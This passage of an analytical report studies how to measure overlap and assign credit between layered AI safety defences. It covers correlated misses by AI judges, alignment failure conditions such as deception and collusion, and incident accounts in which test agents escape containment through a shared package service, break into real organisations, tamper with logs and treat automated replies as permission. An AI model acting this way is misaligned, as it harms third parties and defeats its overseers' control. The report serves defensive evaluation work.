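Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then calculated how much of the judges' excess joint misses difficulty could explain. Difficulty rated by the other two judges alone explained 54 or 62 per cent of the excess, depending on how reviews were counted. Adding the rule layer to the rating reduced this to 32 or 48 per cent.

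This method is circular. If all the judges share a blind spot, the other judges will also miss the actions in it, so the method will label those actions hard and attribute the joint misses to difficulty rather than to the blind spot. Using layers that work differently would avoid the problem, but their misses are weak evidence of what is hard for a judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed instead rated each request by how often attacks succeeded with no defence. Adjusting for this removed 71 per cent of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34 per cent on Llama 2. But all their layers protect the same model, and several depend on its behaviour. A weakness in that model could both make a request easy for the attacker and cause several layers to fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest varying the model while keeping the defences fixed, which their experiment did not do.

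Yang also tested whether joint misses might arise because disguised commands fool two judges at once. After adjustment for difficulty, pairs of judges missed disguised commands together less often than other commands. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because no pair had more than three joint misses among the disguised commands.

Only Yang found a pair of layers that came close to independence, by combining fixed rules with a judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed included one layer that used no model, a statistical check for odd characters and words. On Vicuna it blocked only 7 of the 800 prompts that every layer received. On Llama 2 it blocked 295 of 800, including some that would otherwise have succeeded. But the guard model missed only about 1 per cent of attacks on Llama 2, too few to show whether the two layers miss the same ones. Neither study tested handwritten rules and an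 AI judge together against an attacker who adapts.

### Comparing alignment techniques by argument

Some protections are hard to test on a set of attacks, because developers apply them while training a model and worry most about future systems. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques by reasoning about when each might fail. They considered seven conditions:

1. Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety.
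2. AI capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
3. Models develop strong tendencies to deceive early in training.
4. AI systems collude with each other.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
7. Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | May fail under | Unclear |
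|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | |
| Debate | Has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
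| Representation engineering | Finds and adjusts concepts inside the model | 3, 7 | |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1 | 2, 4 |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains on the result | 1, 7 | |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current models, and they share five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three together is risky. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research into whether developers can combine the two.

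Some of the table's entries are disputable even on the paper's own reasoning. Dung and Mai call extreme capabilities a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. They also write that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but in the table they mark the technique as free of both problems. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

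Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still fail in different models or at different times, so a shared condition in this table is not the same as a joint miss. The table also gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation. The number of shared conditions depends on how the list divides them. For instance, splitting "extreme or sudden" capabilities into two conditions could increase the apparent overlap even if the techniques stayed the same.

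Argument can cover situations that a test set cannot yet contain, such as a model so capable that people can't judge its work. It can also identify a common cause, meaning one condition that weakens several protections at once. Testing two judges on Yang's 560 actions can show how often both miss the same existing attack, but not whether both would fail against a much more capable agent.

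## What operating logs and incident reports show

Operating logs record what each layer of defence blocked, and incident reports describe attacks that got through. Both come from real events instead of a test set, but nobody designed them to show which layers overlap.

A log normally records only the layer that acted, which in a sequence is the first layer to catch the attack. In the 20-attack example, the 8 attacks that both layers can catch are always logged under whichever layer comes first, so a manager who treats the totals as each layer's contribution credits the first layer for its position.

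The tester in that example knows there were 20 attacks, but an operator knows only about the 14 that some layer blocked, because the other 6 look like ordinary traffic. Logs also record blocked attempts, not defeated attacks, so if an attacker fails twice and succeeds on the third try, the log shows two blocks and no miss.

### Running every layer on every input

An operator can fix the first problem by having every layer check every input but letting only some layers block. Engineers often call this shadow mode. If A enforces and B runs in shadow mode, A still stops its 12 attacks, and the log shows that B would have stopped 8 of them. This is the single recorded run described earlier, but on live traffic and with users still protected.

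The main drawback of having B check the inputs A blocked is the extra computing time, as with Uber's detector when every session went to the slower model. These checks need not delay anyone, since B can run them afterwards, and a random sample may be enough. If B flags 67 out of 100 sampled attacks that A blocked, its true detection rate on such attacks is probably within about 9 percentage points of 67 per cent.

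Shadow mode works best for layers that read an input and return a verdict. An output filter has nothing to check unless the model answers the blocked prompt, and a sandbox can't show whether it would contain a program that never ran. To test either one, the operator would have to let the attack continue in an isolated copy of the system. Even for a simple classifier, the record covers only the input that A blocked, not what the attacker would have tried next if B had stopped it instead.

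### Estimating what both layers missed

Once two layers have judged the same inputs, an operator can estimate how many attacks got past both. Suppose A flags 90 attacks, B flags 80, and 72 of these are the same. B caught 72 of A's 90, or 80 per cent. If B's catches are independent of A's, B also caught about 80 per cent of all attacks. It caught 80, so there were about 100:

estimated total = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

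Together the layers flagged 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different attacks, which leaves 2 that both missed. Multiplying the 18 attacks that only A caught by the 8 that only B caught, then dividing by the 72 that both caught, also gives 2.

Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. When two inspectors check the same document separately, software engineers use the method to estimate how many faults both missed.

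The estimate that 2 attacks got past both layers depends entirely on the layers being independent, which the records can't confirm. If 20 had got past both, the records would be identical. B would still have caught 80 per cent of the attacks that A caught, but only 8 of the 28 that A missed.

The true number of joint misses is known in test sets, so the formula can be checked against it. The formula is applied here to three pairs from earlier sections. Two are from Yang's 560 actions, and the third is BARBICAN's classifier with its default block.

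| Pair | Both catch | Only the first | Only the second | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 433 | 52 | 68 | 8 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 471 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 29 |
| Classifier and default | 5,747 | 140 | 1,317 | 32 | 12 |

The estimate is close for the rules and Opus, whose misses were nearly independent. It is far too low for the two AI judges, because they tend to miss the same actions. It is too high for BARBICAN, because the default was slightly better at stopping the attacks that the classifier missed than the ones the classifier caught. An operator with two similar judges should treat the estimate as a minimum that is probably well below the true figure.

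A third layer, C, helps somewhat. Among the attacks that C flags, the operator can count how many A and B both missed and check whether those two layers look independent, but the operator still can't see attacks that all three miss.

The flagged inputs also have to be real attacks. If 9 of the 18 inputs that only A flagged were harmless, the estimate of joint misses falls from 2 to 1. The formula doesn't work on an ordinary sequential log because it divides by the recorded overlap, which is always zero in such a log.

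### The break-in at Hugging Face

When a layer fails or someone leaves it off, the result resembles an unplanned removal test. But there is no matched run with the layer working, and the cases are far from random. An attack that a backup stops rarely leads to an incident report, so published incidents overrepresent attacks that every remaining layer missed.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and searched for the answers online.

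OpenAI had left out several safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. These included the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions that its products give a model, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. The remaining layers were isolated containers, limits on network access, and a monitoring system with staff on call.

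The containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. The agents reached the internet through that service and also used it to exchange messages. The network restriction was supposed to make the service safe to use, but the restriction itself depended on the service being secure.

Some controls blocked the agents at first. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, but agents were on the internet by July 8. On July 9 the network controls blocked an agent that later got out. A log of blocked attempts would record these as successes for the defence, although none stopped the attack.

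The monitoring system produced three relevant alerts:

| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Scanning of the internal network, linked to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Took it offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity, linked to an ExploitGym run | Stopped active ExploitGym runs after investigating |

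On June 27 the detector worked, but the layer as a whole, which includes the staff who act on its alerts, still failed. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), interprets the report as showing that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face's own defences, rather than any of OpenAI's layers, seem to have ended the intrusion into its systems. Dubach, who writes on a personal site, says Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. In its disclosure three days later, Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The July 19 alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI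 connected the two the next day. OpenAI's monitoring and staff stopped the rest of the activity a week after Hugging Face cut off access.

### Replaying the missing safeguards

OpenAI then tested some of the safeguards it had left out. It ran auto-review over recorded runs from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also says that its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims amount to running a safeguard in shadow mode after the fact, on recorded activity.

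A flag in a replay doesn't mean the run would have been stopped, because staff may let it continue, as they did on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted to a block, and OpenAI found that these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident and gives no false-alarm rate with either result, so it is hard to judge how well the same safeguards would work against a new attack.

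In preliminary experiments with new runs, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software set-up from its Codex coding product could reduce the rate at which a model compromised systems outside its task to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The new runs are better evidence because the model could respond to the change. But the instructions and set-up changed together, so the reduction can only be credited to the pair.

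If all these findings hold, the missing safeguards overlapped heavily, and any one of them might have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI reports no test of them in combination, and the incident doesn't show how they work together because they were all absent at once.

Outside investigators examined part of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, so the account of which safeguards worked is still mainly OpenAI's. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate key findings.

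Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13 and that some tried to tamper with logs. Any estimate based on logs assumes that the attacker can't edit them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records that its graders and monitors use, but an operator would need to check this separately for each layer's log.

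### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a simulated network, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had left internet access open.

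Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring. The models kept their safety training. The six runs make up three incidents, which ended differently:

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic says stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered one company's systems in four runs and reached a database | No safeguard identified |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | The package registry's security systems removed it after about an hour |
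| Internal test model | Broke into one company's web application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Removing the package ended only part of the second incident. The model had already used stolen credentials to enter further systems at a security company, and Anthropic doesn't say what ended that access. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

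All three models had safety training, yet Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising that the system was real, so the third row is limited evidence that safety training can serve as a backup when the network is open. Anthropic warns against firm conclusions because the models faced different tasks and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the failure rate of the network configuration. We can't calculate that rate unless Anthropic says how many of the runs had a live connection.

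The prompt made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access, which was true only while the network configuration worked. Once the connection was open, this statement gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. One mistake therefore disabled the network barrier and made the prompt false, a small example of a common-cause failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the configuration fails.

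In the same post, Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration. It had reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, and only afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. This is plausible, but Anthropic published no replay or matched run to support it.

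A search of Anthropic's internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. Near misses like these could be more useful than the incidents for finding backup defences, if someone records what limited each one.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge, across several models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and OpenAI says AISI had also disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model and had not told the agents how they could use the connection. The 8 per cent rate therefore reflects several missing protections together.

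AISI used a simulation to test GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its public release. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

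AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers for the test that produced the 29.2 per cent figure. The published figures compare the three models, but Help Net Security reports no matched run with the classifiers on, so the 29.2 per cent doesn't measure the protection they provide. Their removal score could be anywhere from zero, if they stopped no attacks, to 29.2 percentage points, if they stopped every one.

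The test also did not measure the effect of a human approval step, because an automatic reply took the reviewer's place. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply always told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human reviewer might have stopped some of these attacks by refusing permission, but could not have done so with the two older models, which never asked.

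A later AISI test removed even more defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' own safeguards were off, as was one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network's computers ran automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to its alerts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

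## How to divide credit between overlapping layers

Tests and logs can show that either of two layers would have stopped an attack, but not how much credit each deserves. Philosophers of causation argue about the same problem using a simpler case. Someone throws a ball at a window, and Suzy catches it. Sally is standing behind her and would have caught the ball if Suzy hadn't. Did Suzy's catch prevent the window from breaking?

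One answer is that Suzy's catch didn't save the window, because the window would have survived anyway. Another is that something must have saved it, and since Sally just stood there, it must have been Suzy's catch. Some people who credit Suzy change their minds if a thick brick wall replaces Sally. With a wall in the way, the window was never in danger, and it seems odd to thank Suzy for saving it. Yet her catch makes no difference to whether the window survives in either version.

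Philosophers call this preemptive prevention. It is a problem for the theory that one event causes another whenever the second would not have happened without the first. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) uses "redundant causation" for cases where either of two causes would have been enough alone, so the effect depends on neither. *Redundant causation* (McDermott, 1995) proposes a change to Lewis's theory to deal with such cases.

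Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, compares preemptive prevention to a murder with a backup assassin. One assassin poisons someone's coffee, and a second would have done it if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, but we still judge that the first assassin caused the death. By the same reasoning, Suzy's catch saved the window. Hitchcock makes an exception when the chance of the backup failing is too remote to take seriously. We can then ignore that chance, and Suzy's catch does not count as a cause.

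The exception explains why the wall changes people's answers, since Sally is less certain than the wall to stop the ball. It also suggests that a security layer's credit depends partly on how reliable its backup is, which testers can try to measure.

### Five rules

| Rule | Credit that a layer receives |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The attacks that newly succeed when only this layer is off |
| Standalone | The attacks that this layer stops when the others are off |
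| First-catch | The attacks that this layer is the first to stop, in the order the layers run |
| Shapley value | The average number of attacks that this layer adds, over every order of switching the layers on |
| Degree of responsibility | For each attack, 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes that would make this layer decisive |

Leave-one-out, another name for the single removal test, gives Suzy no credit because the window would survive without her. First-catch gives her full credit because the ball reached her before it reached Sally.

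The standalone rule resembles a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, which Collins illustrates in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands ready with another rock. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Collins warns that this method needs limits, because any event can be made to depend on any other if we hold fixed a sufficiently contrived assumption. Testers have a milder version of this freedom, because a layer's standalone credit changes with which other layers they switch off. A chart should therefore list the layers that were switched off.

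The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a factor decisive. If a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one supporter became decisive, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

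### The rules applied to two pairs

In the removal experiment on ZTAC, Commey found five attacks that get through only when the version-control guard, the sandbox or both are off. Three of the five copy published incidents that affected commercial coding agents.

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Make git rewrite its own settings file | Guard only, because the sandbox has to let git write there |
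| Run a filter program that the repository defines | Sandbox only, because the attacker chooses the filter's name and the guard can't list it in advance |
| Use git's comparison command to read a file outside the workspace | Sandbox only |
| Run a command through git's file-monitoring setting | Either |
| Make git write over a file outside the workspace | Either |

**Leave-one-out.** Removing the guard exposes 1 attack and removing the sandbox exposes 2, so their credits are 1 and 2.

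Standalone credit counts the attacks each layer stops by itself. The guard stops 3 of the 5 attacks, since 2 succeed with the sandbox off, and the sandbox stops 4, since 1 succeeds with the guard off.

**First-catch** credits each attack to the first layer that stops it. The guard restricts a git command before the sandbox confines the running program, so the guard gets credit for the 3 attacks it can stop and the sandbox gets the remaining 2. In the opposite order, the sandbox would get 4 and the guard 1.

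The **Shapley value** averages what each layer adds over the two possible orders. The guard blocks 3 attacks if it is added first and 1 more if it is added second, so it gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The sandbox gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

**Degree of responsibility.** If only one layer catches an attack, that layer is already decisive, so k is 0 and it gets 1. If both catch it, switching off either one would make the other decisive, so k is 1 and each layer gets 1/2. The guard's total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, and the sandbox's is 2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3.

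The descriptor walk and the ban on process creation are a simpler case because both stop the directory swap and neither stops anything else. The ban acts first, since it stops the agent from leaving a program running to make the swap.

| Rule | Guard | Sandbox | Sum | Walk | Ban | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standalone | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First-catch | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
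| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The guard and the sandbox together stop 5 attacks, and the walk and the ban together stop 1. Leave-one-out credits add up to less than these totals because they omit attacks that both layers can stop, while standalone credits add up to more because they count those attacks twice.

When layers work only in combination, leave-one-out instead gives too much credit and standalone too little. For the detector and blocker that stop 10 attacks only by working together, the leave-one-out credits total 20 and the standalone credits total 0. The degree of responsibility also gives a total of 20, because both layers are already decisive. The Shapley value gives each layer 5.

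Only the Shapley value and first-catch always add up to the number of attacks the system stops. First-catch does so because it credits each stopped attack to one layer, and the Shapley value does so because every order of switching on the layers counts each stopped attack exactly once.

### When the order decides the credit

First-catch is easy to compute because an ordinary log already contains the data, but its results depend on the order of the layers. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, describe the same weakness in banking, where analysts have to explain why a forecast built from several models was wrong.

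In their example, a company expects to sell 16 items at $2 each and earn $32. It sells 10 at $1 each and earns $10, so the forecast was $22 too high. Correcting the price first lowers the forecast from $32 to $16, which assigns $16 of the error to price and the remaining $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first lowers the forecast from $32 to $20, which assigns $12 to volume and the remaining $10 to price. Either input can therefore look like the main source of the error, depending on which is corrected first.

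The $6 that moves between price and volume comes from the two mistakes together, since the price was $1 too high on 6 items too many. The analyst's method always assigns it to whichever input is corrected first, just as first-catch assigns the two catches shared by the guard and the sandbox to whichever layer runs first. Mei and Lin recommend averaging over all orders, which gives Shapley values of $13 for price and $9 for volume.

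### Why the Shapley value splits shared catches equally

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the profit that he or she adds to each possible group of colleagues. For n layers, let v(S) be the number of attacks stopped when only the layers in the set S are on, and let |S| be the number of layers in S. The credit for layer i is then the sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i, of

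[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i. The second bracket is the number of extra attacks stopped when i is added to those layers. With two layers, both weights are 1/2, so the guard gets 1/2 × (3 − 0) + 1/2 × (5 − 4) = 2, as before.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties:

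- The credits add up to the total.
- Two layers that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit.
- A layer that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- The credits for two separate sets of attacks can be added together.

The walk and the ban each get credit for half an attack because of the equal-credit property. This property is a judgement about fairness, and no removal test could confirm or refute it. An operator might reasonably give more credit to the cheaper layer, or to the one that blocks less legitimate work.

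Under equal credit, a team can also inflate its share by duplicating its own layer. Suppose A and B each stop the same attack, and the team that runs A installs an identical copy of A. Each of the three layers now gets 1/3 of the credit, so the team's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the system stops nothing new.

According to Chen and colleagues, the computation needed to calculate Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of contributors. The calculation is simpler for layers that block independently. If m layers would each stop an attack, each is equally likely to come first in a random order, so each gets 1/m of the credit for it. A tester who has recorded every layer's verdict on every attack can therefore split the credit for each attack equally among the layers that would stop it. In the 20-attack example, A gets full credit for the 4 attacks that only it catches and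 half credit for the 8 that both catch, for a total of 8. B gets 2 + 4 = 6, and the two credits add up to the 14 attacks that the system stops.

None of this helps unless the tester has decided what removing a layer means. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that makes a prediction from a person's height, weight and gender, where they treat a missing value as zero. A man's gender gets no credit for his prediction if the data record men as 0, but it gets −10 if they record men as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions. The deletion tests on BARBICAN's classifier had the same ambiguity. Averaging over every order doesn't remove it, because every order depends on the same definition of removal.

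### Where Shapley and responsibility disagree

For the two ZTAC pairs, the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility give the same numbers. They can differ when some layers work only in combination. Suppose a sandbox (A) would stop an attack by itself, and so would a detector (B) together with a human reviewer (C). There are six orders of switching them on:

| Order | What completes the protection |
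|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A completes the protection in four of the six orders, and B and C complete it in one each, so A's Shapley value is 2/3 and B's and C's are 1/6 each.

For the degree of responsibility, each of the three layers needs only one change to become decisive. If B is off, removing A lets the attack succeed. If A is off, removing either B or C lets it succeed. So k is 1 for all three and each gets 1/2, which adds up to 1 1/2 for a single attack.

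The Shapley value is the better rule for dividing a fixed total because it reflects that B and C are useless without each other. The degree of responsibility instead measures how close the system is to depending on a component. The sandbox, the detector and the reviewer each score 1/2, which means the system is one change away from depending on any one of them.

The example also shows a weakness in the Shapley value. Under the definitions used here, the detector and the reviewer are one layer. If a chart lists them as one, that layer and the sandbox each get 1/2, but if it lists them separately, the sandbox gets 2/3. The sandbox does the same job in both charts, so a change in its Shapley value may only reflect a change in how the other layers are listed.

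In a philosophical example from Collins, Suzy and Billy push a heavy box across the floor. Billy could move it alone, but he sees Suzy pushing hard, so he pushes less hard himself. The box moves whenever Billy is there and never moves when Suzy is alone, so leave-one-out, standalone and the Shapley value all give Suzy no credit, even though intuitively both of them moved the box.

A filter in front of a diligent human reviewer could be in Suzy's position. If the reviewer would catch everything anyway, given more time, the filter gets no credit for stopping attacks, even though it saves the reviewer hours of work. The operator has to measure that saving separately.

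### Why credit doesn't settle a removal decision

Removing the guard exposes 1 attack if the sandbox is working and 3 if it isn't, but never exactly 2, which is the guard's Shapley value. Likewise, removing the sandbox exposes 2 attacks if the guard is present and 4 if it isn't, but the sandbox's Shapley value is 3. The walk's value is 1/2, which can't be a number of attacks.

Suppose the sandbox is out of action for a fraction q of the time, and attacks arrive regardless of whether it is working. The average cost of removing the guard is then

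(1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q

If the sandbox is down 1 per cent of the time, removing the guard lets through an average of 1.02 more attacks. This number reaches 2, the guard's Shapley value, only if the sandbox is down half the time. It rises to 3 if an attacker can switch the sandbox off or wait until it fails. This is a numerical example of Hitchcock's exception. The two shared catches add less to the guard's credit as the sandbox becomes more reliable.

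One removal decision does follow from the Shapley value. If adding a layer never helps an attacker, a layer with a value of exactly zero adds nothing to any combination, so removing it exposes none of the tested attacks whatever else fails. A leave-one-out score of zero gives no such assurance. (If layers can help attackers, gains in some combinations can cancel losses in others, and even a Shapley value of zero proves little.)

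Some philosophers have concluded that causation has no single measure either. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues against looking for one causal relation behind every case. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, distinguishes three kinds of causation. The simplest is plain dependence, which Fischer applies only where there is no redundancy. A security team can be just as flexible and choose its rule to fit the question:

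| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| What gets through if we remove this layer and keep the rest? | Leave-one-out |
| What would this layer still stop if the others failed? | Standalone |
| Which layer is doing the blocking at present? | First-catch |
| How should several teams share the credit for a result? | Shapley value |
| How close is the system to depending on this layer? | Degree of responsibility |

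### A model safety chart

A chart of which combinations of layers stop each attack lets readers work out any of the five kinds of credit, so there is no need to choose a rule. The chart below shows Commey's results, with one row for each attack class.

| Attack class | Attacks | Sole catches | Minimal cut sets | Joint misses | Untested combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of git | 5 | Guard 1; sandbox 2 | Guard (1); sandbox (2); **guard + sandbox (2)** | 0 | This pair with any third defence |
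| Directory swap while reading | 1 | None | **Walk + ban (1)** | 0 | This pair with any third defence |
| Network | 9 | Request scan 2; egress limits 2; egress limits with approval tier 1 | Request scan (2); egress limits (3); approval tier (1) | 2 | Every pair of network defences |

The number after each cut set is how many attacks its loss would expose. The two redundant pairs, in bold, each have their own entry. A chart with one row per layer would show zero for both the walk and the ban.

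Schaffer describes a dispute among philosophers about cases where two events are each enough to produce an effect. Individualists, among whom Schaffer lists McDermott, count each event as a cause, while collectivists count only the two together. An individualist can accept an entry for the pair, even though it looks collectivist, because it records only which defences would have to fail.

In the network row, one attack appears under two cut sets. In this attack, the agent reaches an address that needs approval by using the automatic permission for another service on the same host. The egress limits and the approval tier stop it only together, so removing either one lets it through. Because this attack is counted twice, the cut sets in this row add up to 6 although they cover 5 attacks. The joint misses are the two attacks that send out a secret in disguised form.

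The remaining 2 of the 9 network attacks failed in every removal test, so nobody knows which defences stop them. They belong under untested combinations, because crediting them to the egress limits or the request scan would be a guess, and leaving them out would make the row look complete when it isn't.

The chart also needs to state the conditions of each test. The sandbox's results come from a system that blocks Python from running when the sandbox is off, and the directory swap was tested only while the broker was reading files.

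Such a chart makes the consequences of a removal easy to follow. If the operator drops the ban on process creation so that software builds will work, "walk + ban" in the second row becomes "walk", and the walk moves into the column of sole catches. Anyone who later considers removing the walk will see that nothing else stops the swap. In a chart of leave-one-out scores, the walk's score would stay at zero until someone reran the tests.

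### What the chart costs

The chart lists only the cut sets that testers have found, so it is shorter than a list of every possible combination. So far, two pairs of Commey's defences need an entry. Three layers that can each stop the same attack share a single entry.

Most of the work is in testing and upkeep. Someone has to run the paired removals, or record every layer's result on every attack, and repeat the work when a layer changes. A team with little time could start with the attacks that would do the most harm and list the rest as untested.

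Managers may still object that they need one figure per layer, because they have budgets to divide and can't study cut sets for every attack class. Mei and Lin report a similar demand in banking, where developers, validators and regulators often need to know how much of a forecast's error came from each model. The request is reasonable when the purpose is to share out credit, and the Shapley value is then the best single figure. The layers' Shapley values add up to the right total and don't depend on which layer runs first.

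It also gives teams better incentives than the simpler rules. The table shows what layer B's team would gain from each of the two upgrades in the 20-attack example.

| Rule | B's gain from duplicating 4 of A's sole catches | B's gain from stopping 4 joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 4 |
| Standalone | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 4 |

Leave-one-out gives the team no reason to build a backup. Standalone gives it no reason to prefer new coverage. The Shapley value rewards both, but new coverage twice as much. This is a sensible default, although the ratio of two to one comes from the equal split and has nothing to do with how likely A is to fail. (The Shapley value also takes 2 attacks' worth of credit from A when B duplicates its catches, which the team that runs A may not appreciate.)

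To decide whether to remove a layer, a manager needs at least two figures for it: what its loss would expose with its partner working (the leave-one-out score) and what it would expose with the partner gone (the standalone score). The range between them is 1 to 3 for the guard, 2 to 4 for the sandbox, and 0 to 1 for both the walk and the ban. The width of each range is the number of catches the layer shares with its partner, so a manager who sees a wide range should check the partner before removing anything. The partner's name has to appear beside the range, because the manager can't tell from "0 to 1" alone which other layer must stay.

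## How regulators and auditors treat redundant protection

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations have relied on backup protection for decades. In process safety, analysts decide how much credit to give each layer of protection for preventing an accident. Nuclear rules limit how much redundant equipment a plant may have out of service at once.

### Credit for independent layers

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident, such as a fire after a tank overflows. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, wrote the standard guide to the method. An analyst estimates how often the hazard arises and multiplies this by each layer's probability of failing when needed. The company then compares the result with a target frequency, as the UK Health and Safety Executive's laboratory explains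 (HSL, 2016).

Suppose a hazard arises 0.1 times a year, one layer fails 1 time in 100 and a second fails 1 time in 10:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

Removing the weaker layer makes the accident 10 times as frequent, and removing the stronger one makes it 100 times as frequent. LOPA credits both layers because it assumes that either can fail.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so an analyst may count only independent protection layers. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a guide to a software product, lists four requirements from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants:

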